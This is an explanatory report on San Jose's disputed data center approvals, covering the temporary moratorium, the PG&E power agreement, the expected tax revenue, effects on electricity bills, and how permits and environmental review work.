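# San Jose's data center approvals and the residents who oppose them

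## Background to the dispute

San Jose, a city of about a million people at the southern end of San Francisco Bay, has spent more than a year recruiting data centers, the buildings that house the computer servers behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. The city council voted on 17 November 2026 to halt approvals, as Menconi reported in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium* (2026). The halt is due to end on 8 December, when the council votes on new development standards. According to KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules*, these would require, among other things, renewable power, recycled water or low-water cooling, sound dampeners and fees toward affordable housing.

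Many residents find both the pause and the standards too weak. On Saturday 5 December a coalition named People Over Data Centers marched a mile from George Page Park to the Equinix Great Oaks data center in the south of the city. They demanded a moratorium, more community involvement and cumulative studies of the effects on health and the environment, according to *San Jose Residents March Against Data Centers* (2026) in The Santa Clara, Santa Clara University's student newspaper. Focal News' *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026), which draws on a report by NBC Bay Area, says dozens of people took part. On 7 December the city released a request by Councilmember Pamela Campos for a 45-day moratorium. The council will also vote on this request on 8 December, and the moratorium needs eight votes to pass.

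Local headlines often call the three-week halt a moratorium too. Residents use the word for something much longer, which the council has not adopted.

### The main actors

Mayor Matt Mahan wants data centers in San Jose under strict rules and calls the proposed standards among the strictest anywhere. Councilmember David Cohen represents District 4, which includes Alviso, the bayside neighborhood where opposition is most visible. Cohen argued against a halt in June and again in August, then joined Mahan and three other councilmembers in proposing the November pause. Deputy City Manager Manuel Pineda heads the city's data center programs, according to Focal News' *San José Council to Vote on Data Center Rules After Intense Lobbying* (2026). Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that owns the local power grid, agreed in July 2025 to provide power for 12 large projects by 2030.

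The opponents include Alviso in Action, a neighborhood environmental group founded by Marcos Espinoza and Jose Villa. The nonprofit Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action leads People Over Data Centers, whose members include Alviso in Action and Mothers Out Front, a group that organizes mothers on climate issues.

### What a data center contains

A data center stores and processes data for users elsewhere. From the street, it can look like any other industrial building. Irene Manzo Jacobs, who lives about a mile from the Great Oaks site and joined the march there, told The Santa Clara that she had shopped beside a cluster of data centers for years without knowing it.

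The San José planning division's public list, *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects*, describes a Microsoft data center in Alviso. The city approved it in April 2025, and construction is under way. The permit covers two single-story buildings with a combined floor area of about 397,000 square feet, roughly seven American football fields. An electrical substation of nearly 100,000 square feet beside them lowers high-voltage power from the grid to a level the equipment can use. The servers turn almost all of that electricity into heat, so the site needs constant cooling. It uses recycled water for this, while the other two approved data centers on the list use air. The permit also allows a water storage tank and 224 standby generators.

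CEQAnet's *San Jose Data Center*, the state's record of the environmental review, limits the backup generators to emergency use, plus up to 42 hours a year for testing, maintenance and reliability.

San Jose distinguishes data centers from "large energy-use projects" by their business rather than by power use. A data center mainly rents server space to other companies. A large energy-use project usually draws 20 megawatts or more for a company's own work, such as making chips or running a laboratory. The list for July 2026 had one large energy-use project under review, a 250-megawatt research and development complex at 5087 Disk Drive. Its capacity is more than twice the maximum of any data center for which the list gives a figure. The entry matches a Google project of the same size in Alviso. Some residents suspect that Google plans to build an AI data center there, which the company denies.

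### Megawatts and homes

Utilities measure the rate at which data centers draw electricity in megawatts (MW). Briefly's *San Jose races to become Bay Area's data center capital*, an automated summary of a news report, equates 1,630 MW with about 1.2 million homes, or roughly 740 homes per megawatt. At that ratio, the Microsoft site would draw about as much electricity as 73,000 homes when running at its maximum of 99 MW.

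The ratio is a rough guide. It implies that each home draws about 1.4 kilowatts on average, which is high for California, so a megawatt probably supplies more homes there. However, a data center does not always run at its permitted maximum. Transcend's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* repeats an International Energy Agency estimate of the same order, that a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

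Figures for how much electricity San Jose's data centers use today are harder to trust. Briefly's *Data centers' huge appetite for power concerns South Bay youth* reports that the city's 21 data centers used just over 80 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 9 MW for all of them together. A single 99 MW site running at a tenth of its maximum would use about as much, so the figure is either incomplete or wrong.

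### Why AI matters, and what the city knows about it

AI is the main reason developers now want so much power. Training a model means running calculations on thousands of specialized chips, often for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes more computing. The chips sit close together, use more electricity than ordinary servers and give off more heat, which the building must remove. San José Spotlight, a local news site, reported in June 2026 that AI-focused centers use significantly more energy and water than others.

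Banks and hospitals also need data centers, and the city cannot say which of its centers serve AI. Pineda told the site that developers do not discuss this with the city, and that officials learn what a center will do only if the developer discloses it. Applications on the city's list describe floor area, height, trees to remove and electrical equipment, but not what the servers will compute. Anyone who calls a particular San Jose project an "AI data center" is therefore relying on the developer's word or inferring it from the project's size.

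### How many there are

In June 2026, Erica Garaffo, who works on large power users in the City Manager's Office, said San Jose had roughly 20 data centers in operation, six under construction and five under city review. San José Spotlight printed the same numbers in August. Neighboring Santa Clara has more than 50 in operation.

In late July, the city's list showed six data centers under review. The sixth was a three-story, 99 MW project at 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road, whose developer applied on 13 July, after Garaffo's June count. The August article probably repeated the June figure of five.

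By 4 December, ten data centers were under review, according to The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026). New applications most likely explain the four added since July. Alice Kaufman of the environmental group Green Foothills had warned councilmembers in the summer that, without a moratorium, developers would hurry to apply before the standards took effect. Part of the rise may come from a difference in what counts as a data center, since July's total would already have been seven with the Disk Drive project included.

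Applications also do not correspond exactly to data centers. The three approved applications on the July list cover seven buildings, which may be why they do not match the six data centers under construction. Of the six applications then under review, three were for downtown sites that would combine a data center with apartment towers. Some of these data centers may never be built. At 323 Terraine Street, the developer asked for permission to build either a data center or a parking garage with the apartments, and at 180 Park Avenue, the developer could still use an earlier permit.

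Other counts measure different things. Sierra Club's *Pause All Data Center Proposals to Allow for Community Outreach* (2026), a joint letter of 20 April from five local groups, refers to 34 data centers in the city's development pipeline but gives no breakdown. That is far more than the 11 that Garaffo described as under construction or under review, and closer to the total of 31 when operating sites are included. The 1,630 MW total comes from electricity requests for 11 projects, and these requests do not commit anyone to build. Forecasts such as the one in Local News Matters' *San Jose's AI data center surge could triple energy demand* (2025) have the same weakness. In that article, the Public Advocates Office, a consumer watchdog within the state's utility regulator, warned that customers could end up paying for grid upgrades if projects are never built or use far less power than promised.

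### What "fast-tracking" refers to

Opponents accuse San Jose of fast-tracking data centers, which city officials deny. In April 2026, Garaffo denied that data centers get any "pre-approval or a fast-track", according to San José Spotlight's *Residents push back against San Jose's data center plans*. Each project goes through environmental review, community outreach and a public hearing.

That is accurate as a description of the legal steps, but the city has tried to speed up the work around them. On *Powering San José*, a web page for prospective developers, the city promises to make it "easier and faster for large energy users to connect and grow" and offers "concierge-style support" with grid connections, zoning and permits. Under the July 2025 agreement, PG&E also pays for six city staff positions to coordinate and streamline projects through approval and construction. In this dispute,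 "fast-tracking" therefore means quicker access to power and dedicated staff help, while data centers must still go through any required hearings.

Some critics stretch the word to cover the standards as well. Dash Leeds of the Sierra Club's local chapter worried in June that standards the city wrote alone could "merely streamline the data center approval process" without strong protections. At the December march, Mani Bekele of Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action made the same criticism of the finished draft. Their criticism is a prediction about how uniform rules will work, and nobody can test it until the city applies them.

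It is also hard to tell whether the help has shortened approvals. According to the July list, the Microsoft site took more than five years from application to approval, and the other two approved data centers took 15 and 18 months. All three were approved before the PG&E agreement. An application for Orchard Parkway, dated November 2022, was still under review. The only project on the list that both entered and left review after the agreement was a 49 MW research facility at 5853 Rue Ferrari, which was approved in December 2025 after three months. But it was not a data center, and its owner was amending an existing warehouse permit, which is a smaller request than a new building.

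In November the city paused all data center approvals until the standards come to a vote. Residents who still say the city is fast-tracking data centers object mainly to how soon approvals could resume.

### Timeline

- **July 2025:** San Jose and PG&E announce their agreement on power for large projects.
- **November 2025:** The council approves exclusive negotiations with the real estate company Prologis over a 159-acre site that belongs to the regional wastewater facility.
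- **20 April 2026:** Five local groups ask the city to pause all data center proposals.
- **21 April 2026:** Residents turn a council policy session into a protest against the city's plans.
- **10 June 2026:** The council's Rules and Open Government Committee directs the city manager to draft uniform standards.
- **August 2026:** Speakers before the same committee call for an emergency moratorium.
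- **19 August 2026:** Residents object to new AI data centers at a city listening session, as Sos reported in *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers* (2026).
- **15 October 2026:** Hundreds attend a meeting at City Hall and many call for a moratorium, according to Gaines (2026), in *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*.
- **Mid-October 2026:** Residents and advocates say the draft standards do too little for health and the environment, as Chu reported in *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short* (2026).
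- **12 November 2026:** Mahan and four councilmembers propose a pause, according to KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*.
- **17 November 2026:** The council adopts the pause.
- **18 November 2026:** The Planning Commission unanimously recommends the standards, with a change to who approves projects, according to Chu (2026), in *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards*.
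- **5 December 2026:** People Over Data Centers marches to the Great Oaks site.
- **7 December 2026:** The city releases Campos's request for a 45-day moratorium.
- **8 December 2026:** Date set for the council's votes on the standards and on the 45-day moratorium.

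## The agreement with PG&E and the money the city expects

The July 2025 agreement eased a long dispute between San Jose and PG&E. In late 2023, city officials voted to look into forming a municipal utility, San Jose Power, while PG&E faced complaints about slow connections, aging equipment and rising rates. They paused that plan in 2025 and chose a deal with PG&E instead, according to CoStar News' *PG&E invests to meet surging demand for Silicon Valley data centers* (2025).

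### What each side promised

The agreement requires PG&E to supply power and improve the grid for 12 large projects by 2030. In a 25 July news release, the City of San José (2025) called it the first of its kind between PG&E and any city it serves, with "clear performance milestones and timelines". City Manager Jennifer Maguire described the commitments as binding, but the release gives no deadlines for individual projects and no penalties for missing them, which makes it hard for residents to judge how binding the commitments are.

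According to Industry Insider's *Data Center First to Connect Under San Jose, PG&E Deal*, the agreement sets objectives for the first ten projects, in North San Jose, downtown and Edenvale, an industrial area in the south of the city. Together the projects would draw 880 MW, about 80% of what San Jose uses now.

PG&E connected the first customer in January 2026 at SV12, a new building on the Equinix campus at Great Oaks, which now has access to 40 MW. PG&E (2026) presented this as a promise kept within six months of signing, but much of the work must have been done before the agreement. The city approved a three-building, 99 MW project at 127 Great Oaks, apparently on the same campus, in January 2017, and a PG&E account manager credited "years of meticulous planning" for the connection. Projects that applied for power after July 2025 will be a better test of whether the agreement speeds up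 connections.

Under the agreement, San Jose mostly contributes staff time. PG&E pays for the six city positions that coordinate these projects, so a company with an interest in new connections funds some of the people who guide the projects through the city's process. Through the "concierge" service, city staff also introduce developers to PG&E's engineers and review possible sites with them. On its web page for developers, the City of San José lists five kinds of industrial and commercial zone that allow data centers with a special use permit.

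City officials deny that they fast-track approvals, but the City of San José's *Powering San José's Tech Future* (2025), a blog post from the month after the deal, described an agreement "to fast-track electric service delivery" for large users. Connecting to the grid sooner can matter as much to a developer as getting a permit sooner.

### Why projects wait for power

The city's page for developers calls access to power "the critical factor" in whether and when a project can go ahead. A site that needs tens of megawatts can't just connect to the nearest street line, so the developer asks PG&E for a certain amount of power, and PG&E's engineers study whether the nearby lines and substations can carry it. PG&E or the developer then has to build whatever is missing. The largest sites connect directly to the high-voltage transmission network, and PG&E has been taking the agreements for those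 connections to the state regulator one at a time.

Google's project on Disk Drive in Alviso would get power three years and nine months after first requesting it, even if the project stays on schedule. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Resolution E-5455* (2026), Google applied to PG&E for 250 MW in March 2025, a year before the city received the building application. PG&E finished its latest engineering study in December 2025 and asked the commission to approve the agreement by June 2026. Construction would start in January 2027, and power would flow in December 2028.

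The site needs its own switching station, underground cables and a substation. It also depends on a new regional transmission line and more than ten other large upgrades in the South Bay. A quick city permit would not remove any of these steps.

Google denies that the project is an AI data center, but the regulator's draft refers to a "data center load". The regulator may be using the term loosely, since elsewhere the draft calls it a retail electric load. Residents who doubt Google's denial can still point to this wording as well as the project's size.

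### New lines and substations

LS Power, a private company that builds transmission lines, is adding two 1,000 MW lines to the area. San Jose's current load is about 1,000 MW, and the city says the lines could triple its electrical capacity.

The city's page for developers gives mid-2028 as the date for both lines. In a later news release, issued when the council approved LS Power's franchise in March, the City of San José (2026) said it expected construction to finish by December 2028. Developers who planned around the earlier date may wait several months longer. PG&E also has to build extra equipment before customers can draw power from either line.

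About 12 miles of the new line will run underground along Monterey Road toward downtown, with another two miles along Los Esteros Road in the north. LS Power will pay San Jose 2.3% of its net revenue for the use of city streets, an estimated $500,000 to $750,000 a year. It will also lay three miles of empty conduit, which the city can use later for fiber optic cables.

San Jose will probably have to share the 2,000 MW with neighboring Santa Clara. A map from Silicon Valley Power, Santa Clara's municipal utility, shows one line from Metcalf to a downtown San Jose substation and the other from Newark to NRS, a substation in Santa Clara. Silicon Valley Power expects its capacity to grow from 700 to 1,300 MW within five to ten years, so its customers will want some of the new supply.

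Data centers also need local equipment to bring power from the long-distance lines to each site. PG&E has proposed $1.5 billion of improvements in the South Bay, including two new substations in North San Jose and one in Edenvale. It would also expand Substations A and B downtown and build a line between them. At the Los Esteros substation, which serves Alviso, PG&E is working with Smart Wires to raise capacity by more than 100 MW, CoStar News reported.

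These projects also serve homes, offices and rail, which makes the bill harder to divide. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, chose the LS Power projects to meet reliability needs in the South Bay. It doubled the planned capacity of the Newark line in November 2024, after its long-term forecast for the San Jose area rose from 2,100 MW to about 3,400 MW. The operator attributed most of that rise to data centers.

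### Tax revenue

The city's main argument for data centers is the revenue they would bring in. Its July 2025 release estimates that each fully operational project will generate $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in utility and property taxes. A city memo cited by Industry Insider puts the revenue from a 99 MW data center at $3.5 million to $6.4 million. *Economic Benefits for San José*, from the city's electricity supplier, San José Clean Energy, gives about $3 million to $7 million for a center of 50 to 99 MW.

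The estimate looks reasonable for a large site that runs near its maximum. A range of $3.4 million to $6.8 million for 99 MW is about $34,000 to $69,000 per megawatt. Mahan expects $2.5 million a year from the 40 MW Equinix building, or about $62,000 per megawatt.

For comparison, data centers account for about $16 million of what Santa Clara's utility pays that city each year in place of taxes, according to a city fact sheet. Data centers buy about half the utility's electricity, so if they use half its 700 MW of capacity, the city receives about $46,000 per megawatt. This is only a rough guide for San Jose, because capacity is not the same as actual use and San Jose taxes electricity differently. Santa Clara's figures also suggest that property tax may add little, since the city keeps only $200,000 to $400,000 of the roughly $6.5 million a year in property tax listed on the fact sheet.

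If all 12 projects in the PG&E agreement brought in the estimated amount, San Jose would collect between $41 million and $82 million a year. That is an upper bound on what data centers would pay, for three reasons. The agreement also includes other large energy-use projects, such as laboratories, which pay these taxes but aren't covered by the city's estimate. Some of the 12 projects will be smaller than 99 MW. Developers may also cancel projects or use less power than they requested, which would reduce the utility tax.

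The biggest problem may be that data centers end up using much less power than they have requested. Data centers across California have asked utilities for 18.7 GW, but state forecasters expect only 4 to 6 GW of demand by 2040, according to CalMatters (2025). If San Jose's projects shrank in the same proportion, the city would receive roughly $9 million to $26 million. It could receive more, since some of its projects already have permits or are under construction.

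The City of San José's *2025-2026 Proposed Budget in Brief* sets aside $567 million for police and $138 million for parks, recreation and neighborhood services. The $41 million to $82 million would equal 7% to 14% of the police budget, or 30% to 59% of the parks budget.

San José is short of money, so the revenue would matter more. The City of San José's *March Budget Message for Fiscal Year 2026-2027* (2026) forecast a gap of $56 million in the General Fund, which pays for most everyday services, and another $27 million the year after. The two gaps total $83 million, almost exactly the top of the range. But the city faces the shortfall now, and PG&E has until 2030 to connect all 12 projects. The City of San José's *2026-2027 Proposed Operating Budget* had to close the shortfall with little revenue from data centers.

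The utility tax also gives the city a financial interest in high bills. The City of San José's *2026-2027 Operating Budget Development Planning* (2025), a memo to senior staff, linked slower growth in utility taxes and franchise fees to the "flattening of utility rates". If data centers lowered everyone's rates, as PG&E predicts, the city would collect a little less from each existing customer, but the new revenue from data centers would probably be much larger than that loss.

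### Jobs

Neither the city's announcement nor PG&E's account of the Equinix opening gives the number of permanent jobs. The only available figure is regional. According to Industry Insider, PG&E expects to connect 15 data centers in the South Bay within five years, with a combined load of nearly 1,300 MW, and says they will create 25,000 jobs, which works out to almost 1,700 per data center.

Few data centers employ nearly that many people once they open, so the total almost certainly includes construction jobs and jobs at other businesses. PG&E also predicts $227 million in property taxes, or about $15 million per center. San Jose expects less than half that per center each year, even including utility taxes, so PG&E's figure probably covers several years or includes taxes that go to other governments.

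### Whether data centers lower electricity bills

Higher utility bills are among the main worries that residents described to The Santa Clara. PG&E argues that data centers will have the opposite effect, and estimated in the city's July 2025 release that every 1,000 MW of new demand could help lower all its customers' bills by 1% to 2%. PG&E spokesperson Stephanie Magallon later qualified the estimate with the words "under the right circumstances", Industry Insider reported.

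The argument depends on fixed costs. A utility has to maintain poles, wires and substations however much electricity passes through them. If customers use more, each unit of electricity covers a smaller share of those costs. PG&E says its grid runs at about 45% of capacity on average, so it should have room for more customers most of the time.

A hypothetical example shows how this works and how it can fail. Suppose a small utility spends $100 million on its grid and sells 1,000 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) each year, and a data center increases its sales by 10%.

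| Situation | Grid costs per year | Electricity sold | Grid cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | 1,000 million kWh | 10.0 cents |
| Data center, no new grid spending | $100 million | 1,100 million kWh | 9.1 cents |
| Data center, $10 million a year of new spending | $110 million | 1,100 million kWh | 10.0 cents |
| Data center, $20 million a year of new spending | $120 million | 1,100 million kWh | 10.9 cents |

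Other customers gain as long as the data center pays more toward the grid than it adds in costs. In this example, they break even if it adds $10 million a year. But the table assumes that the data center pays the same grid charge as everyone else, and customers who connect directly to the transmission network pay different rates. If this one paid only 5 cents per kWh, it would contribute $5 million a year, and any added costs above that would raise other customers' bills.

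The 45% figure is an average, so it doesn't reflect hot afternoons, when the grid is strained, or places where equipment already runs close to its limits. A data center that draws full power on those afternoons may force the utility to build more. Lori Mitchell, who directs San José Clean Energy, told a CalMatters panel that the biggest opportunity was getting data centers to shift their use away from the hottest afternoons.

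Even if PG&E is right, most households would barely notice the saving. A cut of 1% to 2% would take $2 to $4 off a $200 monthly bill. PG&E's rates rose 70% between 2020 and 2025, according to *PG&E went from bankrupt to booming* (Fonseca, 2025). A 2% cut would reverse less than a twentieth of that increase.

The evidence on load growth does not yet show whether bills will go up or down. Romero Cox (2026) wrote in *Overview of large electric load growth trends*, a report for a public electricity supplier in the East Bay, that California's electricity demand was fairly flat for nearly two decades and that utilities now expect it to grow. Rates therefore rose sharply before most of the new data centers arrived, so it is hard to blame data centers for the increase. The flat demand also means that there is little recent history to support PG&E's prediction.

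Mark Toney of The Utility Reform Network, a group that represents ratepayers, thinks the state is moving too fast on weak evidence. "The benefits are very speculative, but the costs are very real," he told the CalMatters panel.

San Jose residents also face a risk on the part of their bill that pays for the electricity itself. San José Clean Energy buys power in advance, and if it bought too much for projects that never opened, someone would have to cover the loss. Mitchell said avoiding this was "job No. 1", and city energy officials are reluctant to buy more until they know which projects will go ahead. San José Clean Energy also says it sets rates so that large customers pay the costs they cause.

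### Who pays for the connections

The Equinix connection is a favorable case for PG&E's argument. PG&E doubled the capacity of its Santa Teresa substation for the project, and PG&E Corporation president Carla Peterman said Equinix paid for the upgrades, which kept the cost off other customers' bills.

Under PG&E's standard rules, a new customer advances the direct cost of its connection, and PG&E refunds the money as the customer's bills come in. PG&E then adds the refunded costs to its own accounts and recovers them from all ratepayers. In its announcement about Equinix, PG&E does not say whether any of the money Equinix pays up front is refundable.

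The commission's draft on Google illustrates the danger with a hypothetical customer that advances PG&E $50 million. In its first year the customer pays $12 million for delivery, including $5 million for transmission. The standard formula assumes that this income will continue indefinitely, so PG&E could refund about $46 million at the end of that year. If the data center then closed, PG&E would have collected $5 million toward a cost of $46 million, and other customers would have to cover the rest.

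The draft would limit each year's refund to the transmission revenue PG&E receives from Google. In the example, PG&E would refund $5 million a year and take ten years to return the full $50 million. Google would have 15 years to collect its refunds instead of ten. The Public Advocates Office asked for a stricter limit of 75% of that revenue, which the commission had applied to earlier agreements with Microsoft and STACK Infrastructure. The refunds in the example would then take more than 13 years. PG&E objected to any change and argued its agreement already protected other customers if Google's demand failed to appear.

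A larger question is who should pay for upgrades that many customers share. Google's refundable advance would probably be less than $80 million. Its site would connect directly to the Newark line, which costs about $1 billion, and would use a quarter of the line's capacity. The draft roughly estimates Google's share of that cost in two ways, at about $163 million and $250 million. Neither estimate includes the ten or more other upgrades the project depends on, many of which the commission expects to cost hundreds of millions of dollars each.

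PG&E replied that LS Power would build the line with or without Google and that thousands of other customers would benefit, so it saw no reason to charge just one customer for part of it. That is fair for the line the grid operator had already planned, but the operator doubled the line's capacity largely because of data centers. If the data centers never use the extra capacity, someone still has to pay for it.

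Electricity customers across most of California will pay up to $102 million for the Newark line in the first year and about $2.8 billion over 40 years. Even if only households paid, the first-year cost would be less than $10 per home. A 1% saving on a $200 monthly bill is worth $24 a year, so one line would not cancel it out, but several more projects of that size might.

The commission has not decided how to divide these shared costs. Since November 2024 it has been considering Electric Rule 30, a standard rule for large connections in PG&E's territory. In May 2026 PG&E, the Public Advocates Office, CalCCA and Sierra Club reached a partial settlement in the case, set out in their *Joint Motion for Adoption of Partial Settlement Agreement* (2026). Under it, PG&E would report every quarter on large customers waiting to connect and every year on those it had connected, but the settlement does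 not cover costs.

The draft would postpone the question for Google by requiring the company and PG&E to follow whatever the California Public Utilities Commission decides on Rule 30. A later version from the commission, dated 16 July 2026, was still marked as a draft.

PG&E has also proposed a tariff (a set of rates and conditions of service) for very large customers. The proposal drew many comments in May 2026, according to Legal Planet's *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share* (2026).

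Other states have written clearer protections into law than California has. CalMatters reported that Oregon will require utilities to keep the grid costs of data centers off household bills, and Minnesota will give very large data centers their own billing category. The only such law California passed in 2025 lets regulators determine whether data centers are driving up costs. San Jose's council cannot add similar protections itself, because the state commission regulates PG&E's rates. The fees in the city's proposed standards would pay for things like affordable housing and would not lower electricity bills.

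### Blackouts and the limits of the grid

Residents could also reasonably worry that so much new demand will cause blackouts. The first ten projects would add 880 MW, nearly doubling the city's current load, and requests to PG&E from data centers in the San Jose area totaled nearly 2,000 MW in July 2025.

The slow connection process offers some protection, because PG&E can hold back a project's power until any new line or substation it depends on is ready. A shortage is therefore more likely to make developers wait, as they have in Santa Clara. That city's utility warned in 2024 that it could not deliver power to every data center then applying to build there. "We're getting close to reaching our system operating limit," said Manuel Pineda, who ran the utility then. He is apparently the same person who now heads San Jose's data center programs.

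The LS Power lines should make San Jose's grid more reliable for everyone, because electricity will have other routes into the city if one fails. How much of that benefit lasts will depend on how quickly data centers use the new capacity. In its November 2024 study, the grid operator also found several local overloads that none of the options it considered for the Newark line would fix. Fixing them will take further upgrades, and the commission has not yet decided how much of the cost data centers should pay.

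## How a data center gets approved in San Jose

Before construction can start, a data center in San Jose needs a planning permit, a decision under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) and a building permit. The developer deals mostly with city staff, but for the largest sites a state agency takes over the environmental study.

### From application to construction

A developer first needs a site where the zoning allows a data center. In the city's Industrial Park zone, data centers need a special use permit. The City of San José's *Special Use Permit* for 300 Holger Way, a site in that zone in North San Jose, was issued on 8 July 2026 and lets Holger Technology Partners turn an existing research building into a data center.

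Even if the zoning is suitable, the Planning Director can approve a data center only after finding that it fits the city's general plan, that roads and utilities can serve it, and that it will not harm the health, safety or welfare of people nearby. The Director must also find that noise, dust, odor and similar effects will be acceptable for neighboring properties, even if those effects are too small to count as significant under CEQA. At the hearing, residents can therefore raise effects that were judged insignificant in the environmental review.

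At Holger Way, a sign about the project went up on 30 January 2026, more than five months before the decision. The city sent notice of the hearing to owners and tenants within 500 feet and posted it online with the staff report. To find out about a project, people who live farther away have to see the sign, check the website or subscribe to a weekly email of proposed projects. The City of San José's *Guide to Public Hearings on Proposed Developments* recommends subscribing to the email.

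The city has also held community meetings on larger projects. According to the City of San José's *Community Meeting Agenda* (2023) for Microsoft's Alviso data center, residents' comments would become part of the public record and help refine the project. That meeting was held at a hotel on North First Street, while the one for Microsoft's other proposed site, on Orchard Parkway, was entirely online, according to the city's *Community Meeting Agenda* (2024).

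| Step | Who decides | Where residents can speak |
|---|---|---|
| Community meeting | No decision; staff collect comments | At the meeting or in writing |
| Environmental review | The city, or the California Energy Commission if the backup generators are large enough | During the comment period on a draft environmental impact report |
| Permit hearing | Planning Director, Planning Commission or City Council, depending on the permit | At the hearing or in writing beforehand |
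| Appeal of a Director's decision | Planning Commission | At the appeal hearing |
| Building permit | City building, fire and public works staff | No public hearing |

The City of San José says data centers normally get approved through a special use permit, which is decided at a Planning Director's hearing. But applicants had requested that permit for only one of the six data centers on the city's July 2026 list of pending applications. Two others had applications for conditional use permits, which the Planning Commission decides, and the three downtown projects needed planned development permits.

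Some projects go to the city council. When a developer needs several approvals, the San José Municipal Code's *Administration and Permits* requires the city to follow the hearing procedure for the highest-ranked one, and a rezoning ranks above all of these permits. That is probably why the council made the final decision on STACK Infrastructure's data centers near Trade Zone Boulevard in May 2023. The Planning Commission had already backed the project unanimously, according to Local News Matters' *Proposed data center spurs North San Jose growth* (2023).

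The choice of permit affects the degree of political control over the decision. The Planning Director is a city employee, while the council appoints the planning commissioners and answers to voters. Chu reported that in November 2026 the commissioners recommended that they approve data centers themselves.

If the city approves a data center, opponents can sue under CEQA. They generally have 30 days after the agency files its notice if the project had an environmental impact report, or 35 days if it was exempt.

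Once the planning permit is final, city staff check the detailed construction plans. At Holger Way they will review flood risk again, because any new utility equipment must be a foot above the expected flood level or protected in another way. The planning permit expires after two years if the owner has not started, although the Director can extend it.

Backup generators also need permits from the Bay Area Air Quality Management District. Microsoft was still getting permits in May 2026, 13 months after the city approved its Alviso center. By then the district had authorized 140 of the 224 gas generators, according to CEQAnet.

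### When the state leads the environmental review

The California Energy Commission has written an environmental impact report for all three data centers on the city's approved list. It does not license data centers, but it has exclusive authority over thermal power plants, which make electricity from heat, of 50 MW or more. A large enough set of diesel or gas backup generators counts as one. The California Energy Commission's *Data Centers*, a web page with figures from 2026, sets out the current rules:

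- **Below 50 MW of generating capacity:** the commission has no role in licensing the generators, so the city normally leads the environmental review.
- **From 50 to 100 MW:** the developer can apply for a "small power plant exemption". The commission studies the project and, if it finds no substantial harm to the environment or energy resources, leaves the remaining permits to the city and the air district.
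- **Above 100 MW:** the generators need a full power plant license from the commission.

The industry has tried to raise the upper limit. According to Capital & Main, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group sponsored a bill to widen the exemption, apparently *CA SB1298*, a 2024 proposal to allow up to 150 MW for generators that only back up a data center. The limit is still 100 MW, according to the commission's page.

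Despite its name, the exemption frees the developer only from the power plant license. The commission must still review the whole project under CEQA, including the buildings. Equinix applied for an exemption for its Great Oaks site in March 2020 and received it in December 2021.

The public had many chances to take part in that review, according to the California Energy Commission's *Great Oaks South Backup Generating Facility Small Power Plant Exemption* (2021). The commission published its first notice in English, Vietnamese and Spanish. It held public meetings on what to study, took comments on the draft report for 45 days and held a formal hearing with witnesses. Robert Sarvey joined the case as a party and challenged the analysis of air pollution, greenhouse gases and alternatives.

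Few other people used these chances to comment. One individual, the air district and Equinix commented during the 45 days, and no member of the public commented at the formal hearing. This was during the pandemic and before the current campaign, so turnout might be higher now. Still, when the state review comes first, the main environmental study will already be finished for residents who wait for the city's hearing.

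### Why so many projects stop at 99 MW

Great Oaks, Microsoft's Alviso center and the proposed center on Silver Creek Valley Road all have a maximum load of 99 MW. Microsoft's Orchard Parkway project comes to 97.8 MW, according to the California Energy Commission. Developers almost certainly stay below 100 MW because that is the limit for the exemption. Above it, they would need a full power plant license for generators that might run only a few hours a year.

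The commission's way of measuring capacity makes the limit easier to meet. Backup generators cannot send power to the grid, so the commission counts only as much of their capacity as the data center could use. At Great Oaks, 36 generators rated at 3.25 MW each and three rated at 0.5 MW each add up to 118.5 MW. But the buildings could draw at most 99 MW, so the commission treated the generators as a 99 MW plant.

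Microsoft's 224 gas generators in Alviso similarly total 100.8 MW for a center with a 99 MW maximum. The City of San José estimates the load at 77 MW on its project page, so 99 MW looks like a legal limit set above the expected load. At 77 MW, the center would use about 22% less electricity than at its maximum, and the city would collect less utility tax.

Similarly, the research facility at 5853 Rue Ferrari, whose plans include backup generators, has a maximum of 49 MW, just under the 50 MW threshold. Limits on the local grid could also keep projects below a round number, but they are unlikely to produce exactly 99 MW at three sites in different parts of the city.

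The exemption limits later expansion. The commission made Great Oaks' exemption conditional on a maximum demand of 99.0 MW, and Equinix must return to the commission before making any change that could increase demand.

### Reports, addenda and exemptions

An environmental impact report (EIR) is the fullest kind of study under CEQA. It describes a project's likely effects, ways to reduce them and alternatives to the project. The agency has to publish a draft, then respond to environmental concerns in the final version. The Great Oaks report covered 21 topics. The California Energy Commission also prepared the *STACK Trade Zone Park EIR* and the *San Jose Data Center EIR*, which covers Microsoft's Alviso site.

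An agency can use an addendum to update an earlier report when changes to the project would not cause new significant effects or make known ones substantially worse. CEQA does not require the agency to circulate an addendum for public comment, so residents may get their first chance to challenge it at the permit hearing.

An exemption means the agency does not have to prepare a report. For Holger Way, the city used Class 32, the exemption for small infill projects. It applies to urban sites of up to five acres that have utilities and no habitat for endangered species, as long as the project would not significantly affect traffic, noise, air or water quality. The Holger Way site is 4.86 acres. The state posted the notice of exemption, the City of San José's *SP25-029 and ER25-243 300 Holger Way Data Center Project* (2026), eight days after the city approved the permit.

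The permit lets the owner install racks for computer equipment inside the 97,800-square-foot building, but not add generators or mechanical equipment. Because the work is so limited, city staff concluded that the project would not cause substantial noise or air pollution, even though there is a mobile home park to the southeast.

That conclusion makes sense for the permit as written, but data centers usually need backup power and a lot of cooling. The owner can apply for generators later under a separate permit. The city would then assess the racks and the generators separately, although CEQA defines a project as the "whole of an action". Opponents could reasonably argue that the city should have studied them together.

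The city could answer that nobody has proposed generators and that a research building may already have enough cooling for a small data center. The permit does not list the center's expected electricity use, so it is hard to judge whether the existing equipment would be enough.

City officials say that every data center goes through environmental review. Holger Way is consistent with that, because a review can result in an exemption. But many residents probably take "environmental review" to mean a study, and the city did not have to prepare one for Holger Way.

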